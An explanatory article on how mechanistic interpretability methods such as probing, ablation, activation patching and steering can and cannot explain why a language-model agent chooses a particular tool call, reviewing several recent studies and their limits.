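# Explaining an AI agent's tool choice or multi-step behaviour from inside the model: what mechanistic interpretability can and cannot establish

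## How a tool call arises inside a language model

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network does by finding the internal computations behind its output. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* that most of its successes come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Language models now also work as agents, running in a loop in which they call a tool, such as a web search or a refund system, take in the result and act again. When an agent issues a refund that nobody asked for, someone has to explain why it made that call, and the written record may not settle the matter. Examining the model's internal computations might, but how much this can establish depends on what happens inside the model between the request and the call.

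### Writing one token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, turns the scores into probabilities, and picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to those probabilities. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process to choose the next one.

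Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and sends it through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running vector the residual stream and described it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own; every layer reads from it and adds something back. Leaving out a rescaling step, one layer does this to the vector at each token:

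new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, a token's vector is its starting vector plus everything the layers have added. The model has a direction for each word in its vocabulary, and it scores the word by how closely the final token's vector matches that direction. Because the vector is a sum, a researcher can ask how much of a score came from one part of the network.

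The two main kinds of parts are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which work on one token at a time. A head gives each earlier token a weight, then uses the weights to copy over a transformed version of what the residual stream holds at those tokens. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward) layer maps the token's vector to a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back down. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes attention as routing and combining information, and MLPs as transforming it and often retrieving facts.

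The division of labour matters for tool calls because the token just before a tool's name may be only a quotation mark, which doesn't itself indicate that the user asked about, say, the weather. Attention heads bring any information about the request to that position from earlier tokens.

### The call and the loop around it

A tool call is text too. Anthropic's developer guide for Claude, *How tool use works*, states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The model writes a request in a fixed format, outside code carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation. *Tool use*, a guide from the open-model platform Hugging Face, shows each step in an example. The prompt contains a question about Paris and the name, arguments and description of a temperature function. The model writes a short string with the function's name, "Paris, France" and "celsius". The developer's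 program runs the function and appends the result, 22, to the chat. The model then runs again on the longer text and writes a sentence giving the temperature.

Tool-call formats vary from model to model. vLLM's *Tool Calling*, the manual for a widely used program that serves models, lists parsers for calls written in JSON (a standard notation for structured data), tagged text and Python-style code. It also documents "auto" and "required" modes, and an investigator would want to check early which one was used. In "auto" mode, the model writes freely and the parser extracts any call from the raw text. In "required" mode, the software forces the output to contain a call, so only the call's content needs an explanation from inside the model.

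An agent repeats this cycle until the model writes a reply without a tool call or something outside stops the loop. An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of reasoning, calls and results on one task. Each result becomes part of the input to the next step, so a web page the agent fetched at step three can affect what it does at step twelve.

In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of fifteen tools, including `search`, `calculate`, `send_email`, `book_flight` and `translate`. Four of the names begin with `get_`: `get_weather`, `get_news`, `get_stock_price` and `get_directions`. Suppose, as a running example, that a user asks an assistant with this list "What will the weather be in Paris tomorrow?" and the assistant replies with a call to `get_weather`.

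That reply contains several decisions at different points in the text. The decision whether to call a tool or simply answer comes at the start. The French AI company Mistral describes the same order, in which the assistant decides whether it needs a tool before naming one. Wu and colleagues' prompts leave the model no choice about whether to call a tool, because they already open the call and stop at the quotation mark before the tool's name.

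The choice of tool comes next, and it takes more than one token. Four tools have names that start with the token "get", so a researcher cannot tell them apart by measuring that token's score. Only the later tokens separate weather from news. Wu and colleagues tried to push a weather request towards `get_news` by altering the model's last layer only at the position where it predicts the first token. The change favoured "get", which the model was about to write anyway, and the model then completed the name as `get_weather`.

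After the tool's name, the model writes the arguments, here a city and a date. Once the tool returns the forecast, the model has to write an answer, repeat the call or call another tool. By then it is processing a longer text, with new activations (the numbers it computes at each layer and token). A good account of why it chose `get_weather` might not explain why it wrote "Paris" or called the tool again.

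### Five ways of examining the inside

Researchers use a handful of operations to look for the source of such a choice, and a toy model can show what each one does. In this model, the vector at the last token of the prompt has just two entries, the score for "get" and the score for "send", which is the start of `send_email`. Three components write to the vector. The model receives two requests, one about the weather and one asking for an email.

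| What each part writes | Weather request | Email request |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head A | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Attention head B | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| MLP layer | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Sum | (3, 1) | (0, 4) |

On the weather request "get" leads by 2, and on the email request "send" leads by 4.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from activations. Subtracting the second entry from the first gives 2 for the weather request and −4 for the email request, so a probe using the rule "positive means weather" sorts them correctly. A real probe combines thousands of entries, using weights it learns from labelled examples. A probe's success shows that the information is present at that place in the network, but Barez and colleagues note that later layers may never use it.

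Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what changes. Setting head A to zero changes the scores for the weather request to (1, 1), which eliminates the lead. Setting head B to zero gives (2, 1), so the model still writes "get", but with half the lead. Researchers usually track scores because the output alone would suggest that head B did nothing. The result also depends on the replacement value, which can be zero, the component's average output, or its output on another input. Replacing head B's output with its value from the email request gives (2, 2), which eliminates the lead.

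Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Copying head A's output from the email run into the weather run changes the sum to (1, 3), so the model now writes "send". The lead for "get" falls from 2 to −2. In the email run it was −4, so head A alone accounts for four of the six points that separate the two requests. Patching the MLP layer changes nothing because its output is the same in both runs, even though that layer pushes towards "send" each time. Patching detects only what differs between two inputs, so the choice of the second input determines what the test can find.

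Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. Wu and colleagues built their vector by averaging activations over a few requests for each of two tools and taking the difference between the averages. Steering changes the activation h to h + αd, where d is the difference and α sets the strength. In the toy model, the email vector minus the weather vector is (−3, 3). At a strength of 0.25, the weather vector becomes (2.25, 1.75) and the model still writes "get". At 0.5, it becomes (1.5, 2.5) and the model writes "send". Successful steering is evidence that a direction can influence the behaviour. It is not enough to explain the behaviour because, as Barez and colleagues caution, the added vector may disturb several things at once or produce its result by a path that the model does not normally take.

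A circuit is a subset of components, with the connections between them, that is thought to carry out a behaviour. Heads A and B form one here. The sum is still (3, 1) when the outputs of all other components come from the email run. Head A alone is not enough, because the scores tie when head B's output also comes from the email run. Barez and colleagues call a circuit sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when everything outside it is replaced in this way, and necessary if removing it damages the behaviour. They report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in behaviour.

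In the best-known real circuit, one attention head feeds another, whereas the toy circuit's two heads are not connected. This circuit lets a small transformer predict C after the sequence A B C A B. The earlier head adds information to each token's position about which token came before it, so the position of C records that B preceded it. At the second B, the later head attends to the position with that record and copies C. Researchers can explain what each head does as well as show that it matters, and an investigator would like a similar account of the `get_weather` call.

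### More concepts than dimensions

The toy model was easy to read because "get" and "send" each had their own entry. Real models have too few dimensions to give everything they represent its own entry. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway through a fifty-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers that could have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

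One proposed answer is superposition, the storage of more concepts than there are dimensions as overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in small networks trained on artificial data. Take three concepts, weather, news and directions, and only two dimensions. If the three are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle:

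- weather = (1, 0)
- news = (−0.5, 0.87)
- directions = (−0.5, −0.87)

Reading a concept back means multiplying the stored vector by that concept's direction, entry by entry, adding the products, and replacing any negative result with zero. When only weather is active, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0. The recovery is perfect, even though the space holds three concepts and has room for only two separate ones. When weather and news are both active, the stored vector is (0.5, 0.87) and each of them reads 0.5, half its true strength. When all three are active, the vectors cancel out completely. The scheme therefore works well only if concepts are rarely active together. Spaces with thousands of dimensions reduce this problem because they can hold a great many directions that are nearly at right angles and so interfere only slightly.

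The overlap causes two problems for an investigator. The first entry of the vector responds positively to weather and negatively to the other two concepts, so no single label fits it. Intervening on one concept also changes the readings for others. For example, adding the weather direction while news is active lowers the news reading from 1 to 0.5.

It is still unclear how much large language models rely on superposition. Many of their neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which researchers call polysemanticity, but Barez and colleagues treat superposition in these models as a hypothesis. Polysemanticity can also arise in networks with more than enough neurons to represent each concept separately. The hypothesis has still shaped the field's tools, especially sparse autoencoders, which try to split an activation into the separate directions that make it up.

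### One behaviour, one mechanism

Researchers who use these methods hope that a behaviour, such as calling `get_weather` when asked about the weather, has one identifiable mechanism that produces it and does little else. Finding that mechanism would then explain the call, and switching it off would prevent the call without side effects. Aghzal and colleagues call a large part of this hope localizability, the assumption that a few components and token positions within one step account for what the model did.

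The match breaks down if one component serves many behaviours. Aghzal and colleagues studied a web agent running on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The agent had to choose its actions from a list of what each page offered, but about a third of its actions referred to page elements that were not on the list. They tried to fix this by amplifying attention heads and damping MLP layers. Their best setting, which amplified every head in layer 22 and halved three MLP layers, corrected 8.9% of the bad actions and spoiled 2.4% of the good ones. When they amplified the heads in layer 27 as well, they corrected only 5.9% of the bad actions and spoiled 27.6% of the good ones. Amplifying whole layers doesn't show which heads are responsible. But the heads in layer 27 evidently affect actions that were already correct, so nobody could adjust them to change only the bad ones.

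It also breaks down if several routes lead to the same behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a two-step route, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a shortcut that skips Texas. The web agent also had two routes to a value, through the list of available actions or through its own history. When Aghzal and colleagues scrambled the list, the agent's decision changed only if the list was its sole source. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same value earlier in the task and recovered it from its history.

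The same could happen in the weather assistant. If the user asks about Paris and later about Rome, the model might copy the second `get_weather` from the tool list or from the earlier call, and the text would be the same. If an investigator ablated the route through the tool list and the model still made the call, they might wrongly conclude that the list had played no part, when the model had switched to copying from the earlier call because of the ablation.

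## Deciding which part of the behaviour to explain

The question "Why did the assistant call `get_weather`?" is too broad for any of these methods. Activation patching, for instance, needs a second run to copy activations from and a token whose score measures the effect. So an investigator first has to decide what to compare the call with, which token to measure and which second prompt to run, and each decision leaves something out of the explanation.

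### Rather than what?

A why-question usually implies a comparison. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, retells the philosopher Garfinkel's story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a journalist asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied, "That's where the money is." His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than something else, but not why he robbed anything at all.

Miller builds on the philosopher Lipton's rule that to explain why P happened rather than Q, one cites a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of the case where Q did not happen. The explanation leaves out causes common to both cases. Oxygen helps a barn burn down, but people blame the dropped cigarette because barns that don't burn contain oxygen too.

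Miller also separates "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is only imagined, from "Why P here but Q there?", where both events happened. People usually ask the first question about an agent, but patching addresses the second, because it compares two actual runs. To study why the assistant called a tool rather than answering, an investigator must find another prompt on which it does answer and use that run in place of the imagined alternative. A close match may be hard to find in a live environment, where web pages change between runs.

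For the weather assistant, three reasonable questions lead to three different experiments:

| Question | Token to watch | Possible comparison prompt | What the comparison leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why call a tool rather than answer directly? | First token of the reply | "What does the word 'weather' mean?" | The tool instructions, which both prompts contain |
| Why `get_weather` rather than `get_news`? | First token at which the names differ | "What is in the news in Paris today?" | Why the assistant called any tool |
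| Why "Paris" rather than "Rome"? | The city in the arguments | "What will the weather be in Rome tomorrow?" | Why it chose the weather tool |

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows that the choice of comparison prompt affects which part of the behaviour the experiment explains. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence locates where the model represents the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where it handles the landmark. Neither result supports claims about prompts unlike the ones in the experiment.

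The right token is less obvious when a model reasons in writing before it acts. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes on two reasoning models to predict whether each would call a tool. Before the first reasoning token, the probes scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was close to 1 again by the end. The early prediction matched the final one in over 80% of cases. An investigator may therefore need to look at both the start and the end of the reasoning to find where the leaning began and whether it changed.

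Whether the model needed a tool is another separate question. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would fail a task without a tool. The probes scored between 0.89 and 0.96 on the same scale across six models. But one of those models, Llama-3.3-70B, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Its activations contained information about whether it needed a tool, but that information evidently did not determine whether it called one.

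### Whether to call at all

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, narrowed the question almost as far as possible by asking why a model calls a tool rather than replying in text. They worked mainly on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with its reasoning mode switched off. Qwen3-8B starts every tool call with a special marker token, so the decision to call is visible in the first token of the reply. This meant they could count a call whenever the marker was the most likely first token.

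Gong and colleagues compared pairs of prompts that differed in a single verb. Each prompt contained a programming task, a `write_file` tool and the usual scaffold, meaning the fixed role instructions, tool descriptions and format templates that surround a request. One prompt might begin "Save the function body in solve.py" and the other "Explore the function body in solve.py". In each pair, one prompt used a verb of execution, such as "save", "write" or "build", and the other used a verb of analysis, such as "explore", "discuss" or "review". They kept only pairs in which changing the verb flipped the first token. They collected 500 such pairs, using 300 to develop their explanation and 200 to test it.

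The filter makes the contrast clean, but it also removes every task on which the verb made no difference, so the explanation doesn't cover whatever decided those cases. A verb's effect also varies with the available tool. With `write_file` available, "Review" led to a call on 4% of requests, but when Gong and colleagues instead offered a tool for submitting reviews, it led to a call on every request. The effect apparently depends on whether the available tool can do what the verb asks.

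Copying the residual stream from the execution run into the analysis run, one layer and one token position at a time, showed where the verb took effect. In early layers the patch worked best at the verb, but in later layers it worked at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the start of its reply. At layer 24 of 36, patching that last token produced a tool call on all 200 held-out analysis prompts. A probe could distinguish the two kinds of request at layer 1, so the information was readable long before the model had formed the state that controlled the call.

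Gong and colleagues then replaced the individual patches with one average, the tool-call vector:

μ = average over 300 pairs of (h on the execution prompt − h on the analysis prompt)

Here h is the residual stream entering layer 24 at the last prompt token. Adding μ on the held-out analysis prompts raised the marker's average score from 25.11 to 32.50. Subtracting it on the execution prompts lowered the score from 32.28 to 24.80. They divided each change by the original gap between the two kinds of prompt:

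sufficiency = (32.50 − 25.11) / (32.28 − 25.11) = 1.03

necessity = (32.28 − 24.80) / (32.28 − 25.11) = 1.04

A value of 1 means that the vector moved the score as far as changing the verb did. Adding μ made every analysis prompt produce a call, and subtracting it stopped the call on every execution prompt. In a separate control set, adding a random vector of the same length produced calls on 18.7% of analysis prompts, and subtracting one stopped 2.3% of calls, so the vector's direction matters as well as its length. Subtracting μ establishes "necessity" only for these prompts, and the model might still produce a call by another route on different ones.

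### A default that some requests suppress

Because μ is a difference between two states, the paired prompts cannot show whether execution verbs push the model towards a tool call or analysis verbs push it away from one. To distinguish these possibilities, Gong and colleagues added requests with neutral verbs such as "Handle" and "Consider". The mean probability of a call was 0.85 on neutral requests and 0.004 on analysis requests. They concluded that the scaffold gives the model a strong default to call, which analysis verbs suppress and execution verbs mostly leave unchanged.

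They also removed parts of the scaffold. With only the format template, which tells the model how to write a call, the probability was close to 1 for both neutral and analysis requests. Without the template it was almost zero for both. When they left out only the tool description, the probabilities were 0.95 and 0.41. The template thus creates the default, and the tool description helps make the behaviour depend on what the user asked. Patching between the paired prompts could not have revealed the template's role, since the template is identical in both.

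The difference between the two kinds of prompt builds up mostly in layers 20 to 23, and MLP layers supply 78% of it. Gong and colleagues broke the output of these MLPs into features, directions that each stand for roughly one concept. Features more active on analysis prompts contributed about twice as much to the difference as those more active on execution prompts. Switching off five of the strongest suppressing features raised the call rate on analysis prompts from 3.0% to 25.5%, while switching off random suppressing features from the same layers gave a rate of 2.5%. This is good evidence that the five features suppress calls, although most analysis prompts still produced no call with them switched off.

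The figure of 0.85 probably overstates the strength of the default, because three of the neutral verbs, "Handle", "Use" and "Process", are mild instructions to act. When Gong and colleagues supplied the task with no verb, the model called the tool 32.3% of the time. That is still far above the rate for analysis verbs, so the evidence still supports suppression.

### Beyond the paired prompts

After adjusting the vector's length for each new kind of task, Gong and colleagues could use it to start and stop every call in their single-request tests on web search, database queries and email. The vector was less effective in multi-turn trajectories from τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, with 16 to 43 tools available and up to 15,690 tokens of context. Subtracting it stopped 36.7% of the calls Qwen3-8B would have made, and adding it produced calls on 70.0% of the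 turns where the model would have written text. Random vectors of the same length changed 1.5% and 0% of these decisions, respectively.

So nearly two thirds of the calls still happened after the vector was subtracted. Subtraction lowered the marker's score by 5.55 on average, which suggests that it often reduced the score, but not by enough to stop the call. The earlier conversation may have given the call a larger lead, or supported it in a way that the vector does not capture. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Results also varied between models, each of which had its own vector. Subtraction stopped 97% of calls in the larger Qwen3-14B, while addition produced calls on only 7.5% of text turns in Qwen3.5-4B.

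A single vector that controls a decision also need not come from a small circuit. In an appendix, Gong and colleagues used an automated search to identify 18 important components of Qwen3-8B. Copying those components' outputs from the execution run into the analysis run recovered essentially all of the call score, but random sets of the same size recovered 98% of it. They then ran a harder test, keeping only the most important connections in the model and replacing the rest with their values from the analysis run. With 2,000 connections, the reduced model included all 18 components but recovered none of the difference between the prompts. With 100,000 connections among 1,075 components, it recovered 81%. The tool-call vector seems to combine contributions from many components. Finding the vector is useful for controlling the call, but it explains little about how the model combined those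 contributions.

### Another explanation of unnecessary calls

In *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) started from a different failure, which they call structural alignment bias. This is a model's tendency to call an irrelevant tool when the details of the request fit the tool's parameters. For example, a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store, but the only available tool checks the Nintendo Switch store. The model fills in the tool's parameters for title and region and calls it anyway.

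Liu and colleagues built 5,050 such mismatches and tested five models. When requests were paired with random tools, the models made a call at most 0.16% of the time. When the tool's parameters fitted the request, the rate was between 10.5% and 41.9%, and adding more fitting parameters raised it to as much as 90.4%. They then replaced one parameter with another that the request did not mention, leaving the request unchanged. Qwen3-8B's call rate fell from 53% to 23%, which is strong evidence that the fit between parameters and request contributes to the mistake.

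To find the mechanism, they estimated how much each attention weight affected the model's preference for the tool-call marker over words that typically open a refusal, such as "I" and "None". They added up these effects over stretches of the prompt, such as the tool definition or the user's question. They compared groups of prompts with altered versions, so they didn't need pairs that matched token by token. They found two sets of attention pathways. One checks whether the tool serves the user's purpose and suppresses the call, and the other matches details to parameters and promotes the call.

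Scaling the attention weights supported this account. In Qwen3-8B, removing the matching pathways reduced the call rate on mismatched tools from 53% to 10%, while doubling their strength raised it to 95%. Removing the checking pathways raised the rate to 100%, and doubling their strength reduced it to zero. A milder adjustment of both kept errors low on tools that Liu and colleagues had not used to find the pathways. On a general tool-use benchmark, this adjustment lowered Qwen3-8B's score by four points on single calls and raised it by four on parallel ones.

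The two accounts mostly answer different questions. Gong and colleagues varied the request to explain why a model leaves a usable tool unused when the user asks for discussion, while Liu and colleagues varied the tool to explain why a model calls one that cannot help. Liu and colleagues also measured only attention weights, so they could not have discovered the MLP features that dominate Gong and colleagues' explanation. Attention may gather the evidence that the MLPs then use to make the call more or less likely.

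The two accounts differ on why a call becomes less likely when a parameter no longer fits. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to weaker promotion of the call. But if the scaffold already sets a default to call, the misfit could instead be strengthening suppression. The lower call rate is compatible with either explanation, though the scaling results suggest that something actively promotes the call. A direct test would be to scale Liu and colleagues' pathways in Qwen3-8B and measure how far the state at layer 24 moves along the tool-call vector. Neither study reports this test, so it is unknown whether the two mechanisms act through the same state.

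### An average tendency or one particular call

Both studies explain what a model tends to do over hundreds of prompts, but someone investigating an incident usually has one tool call to explain. An average can describe a mechanism that no single prompt uses. Suppose half of all weather requests depend entirely on attention head A and the other half on head B. The average would show the two heads contributing equally, although each request depends on only one of them.

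The circuit found for a task can depend on the prompts used to find it. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced a circuit for each of 1,000 sentences on which GPT-2 small, an early language model, had to make a verb agree with its subject. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, and the groups had almost no connections in common. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem with variants of a single task. A circuit found on one variant reproduced the full model's behaviour on all the others in fewer than half of the pairs tested. These tasks are much simpler than tool calling, but an agent's prompts vary at least as much, so there is little reason to expect a single circuit to cover them.

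The alternative is to trace the prompt that led to the incident. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, do this from a single run, without a comparison prompt. They work backwards from the answer, looking for the signals that made each attention head attend where it did. On a task of working out which of two people received something, GPT-2's circuits depended heavily on the order of the names, while those of another small model, Pythia, depended on finer details of wording. Tracing one prompt avoids averaging over different mechanisms, but the result may not hold for the next request, even if a user would consider it the same.

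Sampling adds another difficulty, because the same prompt can produce a tool call on one run and text on the next. Suppose the model gives a call a probability of 0.6 and the software samples it. The investigator then finds that deleting one sentence from the prompt lowers the probability to 0.3. Deleting the sentence halves the number of calls over many runs, but the drop in probability doesn't show whether the deletion would have prevented this particular call.

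The answer depends on how the software turns random numbers into tokens. It might draw a number between 0 and 1 and make the call whenever the number is below the call's probability. If the deletion lowers that probability from 0.6 to 0.3 and the number drawn stays the same, draws below 0.3 still lead to a call but draws between 0.3 and 0.6 no longer do, so the deletion would have prevented half of the original calls. If the software instead made the call after the deletion whenever the number was above 0.7, the probability would still be 0.3, but the deletion would have prevented all of the original calls, because they came from draws below 0.6.

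Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* that two causal models can predict the same results for every intervention and still give different answers about what would have happened in a particular case. They add random noise to each token's score, pick the token with the highest total, and keep the noise fixed when they alter the model. In the example above, this gives an answer of one half. Because the data cannot settle which method to use, they justify theirs by its simplicity and its long use in research on decision-making. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same method, under which an intervention can replace the original token only if that token's odds fall relative to another's.

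Random sampling is not a problem if the software always takes the most likely token, as Gong and colleagues assumed when they counted calls. Otherwise, an operator who knows the sampling method and has recorded its random state can rerun the step with the same noise. Without that record, an investigator can report that deleting the sentence lowers the chance of a call from 0.6 to 0.3, but cannot say whether this particular call would still have happened.

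## Reading which tool the model will pick, and switching it

Two fairly simple tests can give some information about the call to `get_weather`. An investigator can try to predict the tool's name from the model's activations before the model writes it, or alter those activations and see whether the name changes. Wu and colleagues ran both tests on three families of open models, and a later version of their paper added controls that changed how the results should be interpreted.

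### Tool vectors

Wu and colleagues record the residual stream, h, at the quotation mark just before the tool's name. For each tool, they average h over two or three example requests to get a tool vector:

v(tool) = average of h over the example requests for that tool

To read a new request, they compare its h with every tool vector using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths:

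cos(h, v) = (h · v) / (|h| |v|)

The tool with the highest cosine is the prediction. To switch the call from tool a to tool b, they steer with the difference between the two tool vectors, at a strength of 0.7:

new h = h + 0.7 × (v(b) − v(a))

Suppose activations had only two entries, with (4, 1) as the vector for `get_weather` and (1, 4) as the vector for `search`. If the question about Paris produced (3, 2), its cosine would be 0.94 with `get_weather` and 0.74 with `search`, so the readout would predict `get_weather`. Steering towards `search` adds 0.7 × (−3, 3), which moves the state to (0.9, 4.1). The cosine is then 0.44 with `get_weather` and almost 1 with `search`. If the model's computation depends on these directions, it should write `search`.

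Real tool vectors are much harder to tell apart, because every prompt contains the same long tool list. In a middle layer of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, the vectors for two requests have an average cosine similarity of 0.998 if the requests need the same tool and 0.996 if they need different tools. Subtracting the average vector over all requests removes most of what they share. The nearest tool vector then identifies the right tool for 94 to 98% of requests on the fifteen-tool list, although Wu and colleagues wrote each of these requests to fit one tool.

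### How often the switch works

Wu and colleagues tested all 210 ordered pairs of a starting tool and a target from a set of fifteen tools. They ran the test on eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, with requests they had not used to build the tool vectors. Steering at the last layer made the model write the target's full name in 56 to 78% of pairs. Without steering, the models named the target in at most 3 of the 210 pairs, and random vectors of the same length did no better in the three models the team examined most closely. Because the pairs reuse the same fifteen requests and fifteen tools, the uncertainty is about 20 percentage points either way, which is larger than it would be for 210 independent trials.

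Most of the failures come from the shared token "get". A last-layer edit at one token can affect only the next token, so it cannot determine which of the four `get_` tools follows. Each of the other eleven tools can be reached from fourteen starting tools, which gives 154 pairs. Each of those eleven can also be switched to at most one `get_` tool, the one the model writes after "get", which adds 11 pairs and brings the ceiling to 165. None of the twelve switches between `get_` tools worked in these eight models. The two best models switched 163 of the possible 165 pairs.

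The ceiling matters for the weather assistant because `get_news` is one of its more likely mistakes. Wu and colleagues found that they could separate the `get_` tools by writing their shared prefix into the prompt and steering at the prefix's last token. At the last layer, this switched the tool in 31 to 36 of 36 trials, depending on the model.

Success also depends on the tool list. With 150 randomly sampled tools, the three models tested named the target in only 20 to 25% of pairs. In a similar test, the first token was still right in at least 90% of trials, so the edit probably still worked on that token and the errors came later in the name. On airline, retail and general API lists from two benchmarks, with newly worded requests, the eight models reached the target in 31 to 53% of trials.

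When steering changes the tool name, the arguments change with it. Given the request "Set alarm for 7am" and steered towards `get_stock_price`, Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model, called that tool with the invented ticker ALRM. Writing the target's name directly into the prompt changes the arguments in much the same way. Steering evidently needs to change only the name the model writes, not how it interprets the request, to produce a well-formed call.

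### What stricter scoring changed

The first version of the paper, from May 2026, reported a success rate of 83 to 100% and concluded that a single direction for each pair of tools carries the choice. The current version makes neither claim.

Most of the drop in the success rate comes from stricter scoring. The original program checked only the first token of the tool's name. When Wu and colleagues asked Gemma 3 4B for "help with dinner tonight" and steered it towards `get_directions`, it named `get_weather`, which would have counted as a success because both names begin with the same token. They have since scored the same 210 outputs per model both ways. Checking only the first token gives success rates of 81 to 100%, close to the range from May, while requiring the full name gives 56 to 78%. On one retail tool list, requiring the full name cut Gemma 3 4B's score from 50% to 10%.

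A different experiment undermines the claim about a single direction. Wu and colleagues took two prompts of equal length that asked for different tools and measured the difference between the model's states on them. They split this difference into a part along the steering direction and a remainder, then added the whole difference and each part separately to the first prompt's state. In layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole difference moved the first-token scores 76% of the way to those of the second prompt. The part along the steering direction moved them 35% of the way, and the remainder 20%. The steering direction has more effect for its length than the remainder, but much of the choice depends on differences outside that direction.

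### The request or the choice?

A readout can predict the right tool without detecting a choice. The request "What will the weather be in Paris tomorrow?" makes the right tool obvious, and the activations contain information about the request. A classifier that detects the word "weather" in them would predict the right tool nearly every time, whatever the model was about to do.

Wu and colleagues tested this with a sentence encoder, a small separate model that turns a sentence into a vector. They gave it only the request, with no tool list and no activations from the model under study. On the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of tool calls, it identified the right tool for 81% of requests. Readouts from four base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, scored 61 to 82%, although the models wrote the correct call only 2 to 10% of the time.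 The text of the request is enough to explain the readouts' scores, so they are much weaker evidence that the models had knowledge they failed to use.

Instruction-tuned models wrote the right tool name 90 to 95% of the time on the same benchmark, while their readouts scored 53 to 74%. Someone who only wants to know which tool such a model will call would do better to let it finish writing the name.

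The model's mistakes make a better test, because there the right tool and the chosen tool differ. Wu and colleagues used MetaTool, a benchmark that offers ten similar tools per request, and counted how many wrong calls each method predicted:

| Model | Wrong calls | Readout from activations | Sentence encoder | Tool whose description is closest to the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 274 | 156 | 73 | 106 |
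| Llama 3.1 8B | 227 | 104 | 67 | 97 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 282 | 62 | 67 | 104 |

Gemma's activations contain information about its own errors that the request alone doesn't provide. For Llama, the readout barely beats choosing the tool with the closest description, and for Qwen it does worse. Gemma's readout predicted more of Qwen's errors (125) than Qwen's own readout did.

Wu and colleagues also showed the models the same ten tools in two different orders and looked at requests where the order changed the answer. A readout that depended only on the request would be the same for both orders. Gemma's last-layer readout matched the model's answer for the same order in 172 of 328 trials and its answer for the other order in 75. The counts were 76 and 76 for Qwen, and 92 and 80 for Llama. Qwen's readout from a middle layer tracked the change in answer once the prompt included the start of the answer,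 but Wu and colleagues tried this only after seeing the first result.

So the evidence that a tool choice can be read from inside the model is reasonably good for one small model, Gemma, and patchy for the other two. Even in Gemma, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the readout might reflect how the model interprets the request and the tool list before it has chosen a tool.

### Raising the score of a word

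Steering can also work for a trivial reason. If the steering vector contains some of the direction the model uses to score "search", adding the vector will raise that score. That would switch the call, but an investigator would learn no more from it than from typing the word.

To check this, Wu and colleagues compared three vectors of equal length at each depth: the steering vector, the same vector without the part that affects the scores of the two names' first tokens, and a vector that raises only the score of the target's first token. The table shows how many of 210 pairs each vector switched at the last layer and at one middle layer per model.

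| Model and layer | Steering vector | Without the token-score part | Token score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, middle | 92 | 93 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 4B, last | 119 | 0 | 136 |
| Qwen 3 4B, middle | 125 | 113 | 45 |
| Qwen 3 4B, last | 150 | 3 | 165 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, middle | 53 | 51 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, last | 125 | 0 | 159 |

Steering at the last layer is an indirect way of raising one token's score, and raising it directly works better. The headline result of 56 to 78% comes from this layer, so on its own it is little evidence of how the model chooses.

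The middle layers are more informative because the steering vector works almost as well there without the token-score part, while the token-score vector has much less effect. Later layers must therefore be turning something else in the steering vector into a tool name. Wu and colleagues picked the middle layers partly because this contrast was large there, but it persisted when they repeated the test with other requests. The contrast lasts only a few layers. Three layers further on in Gemma, the steering vector switches 105 pairs and the token-score vector switches 100.

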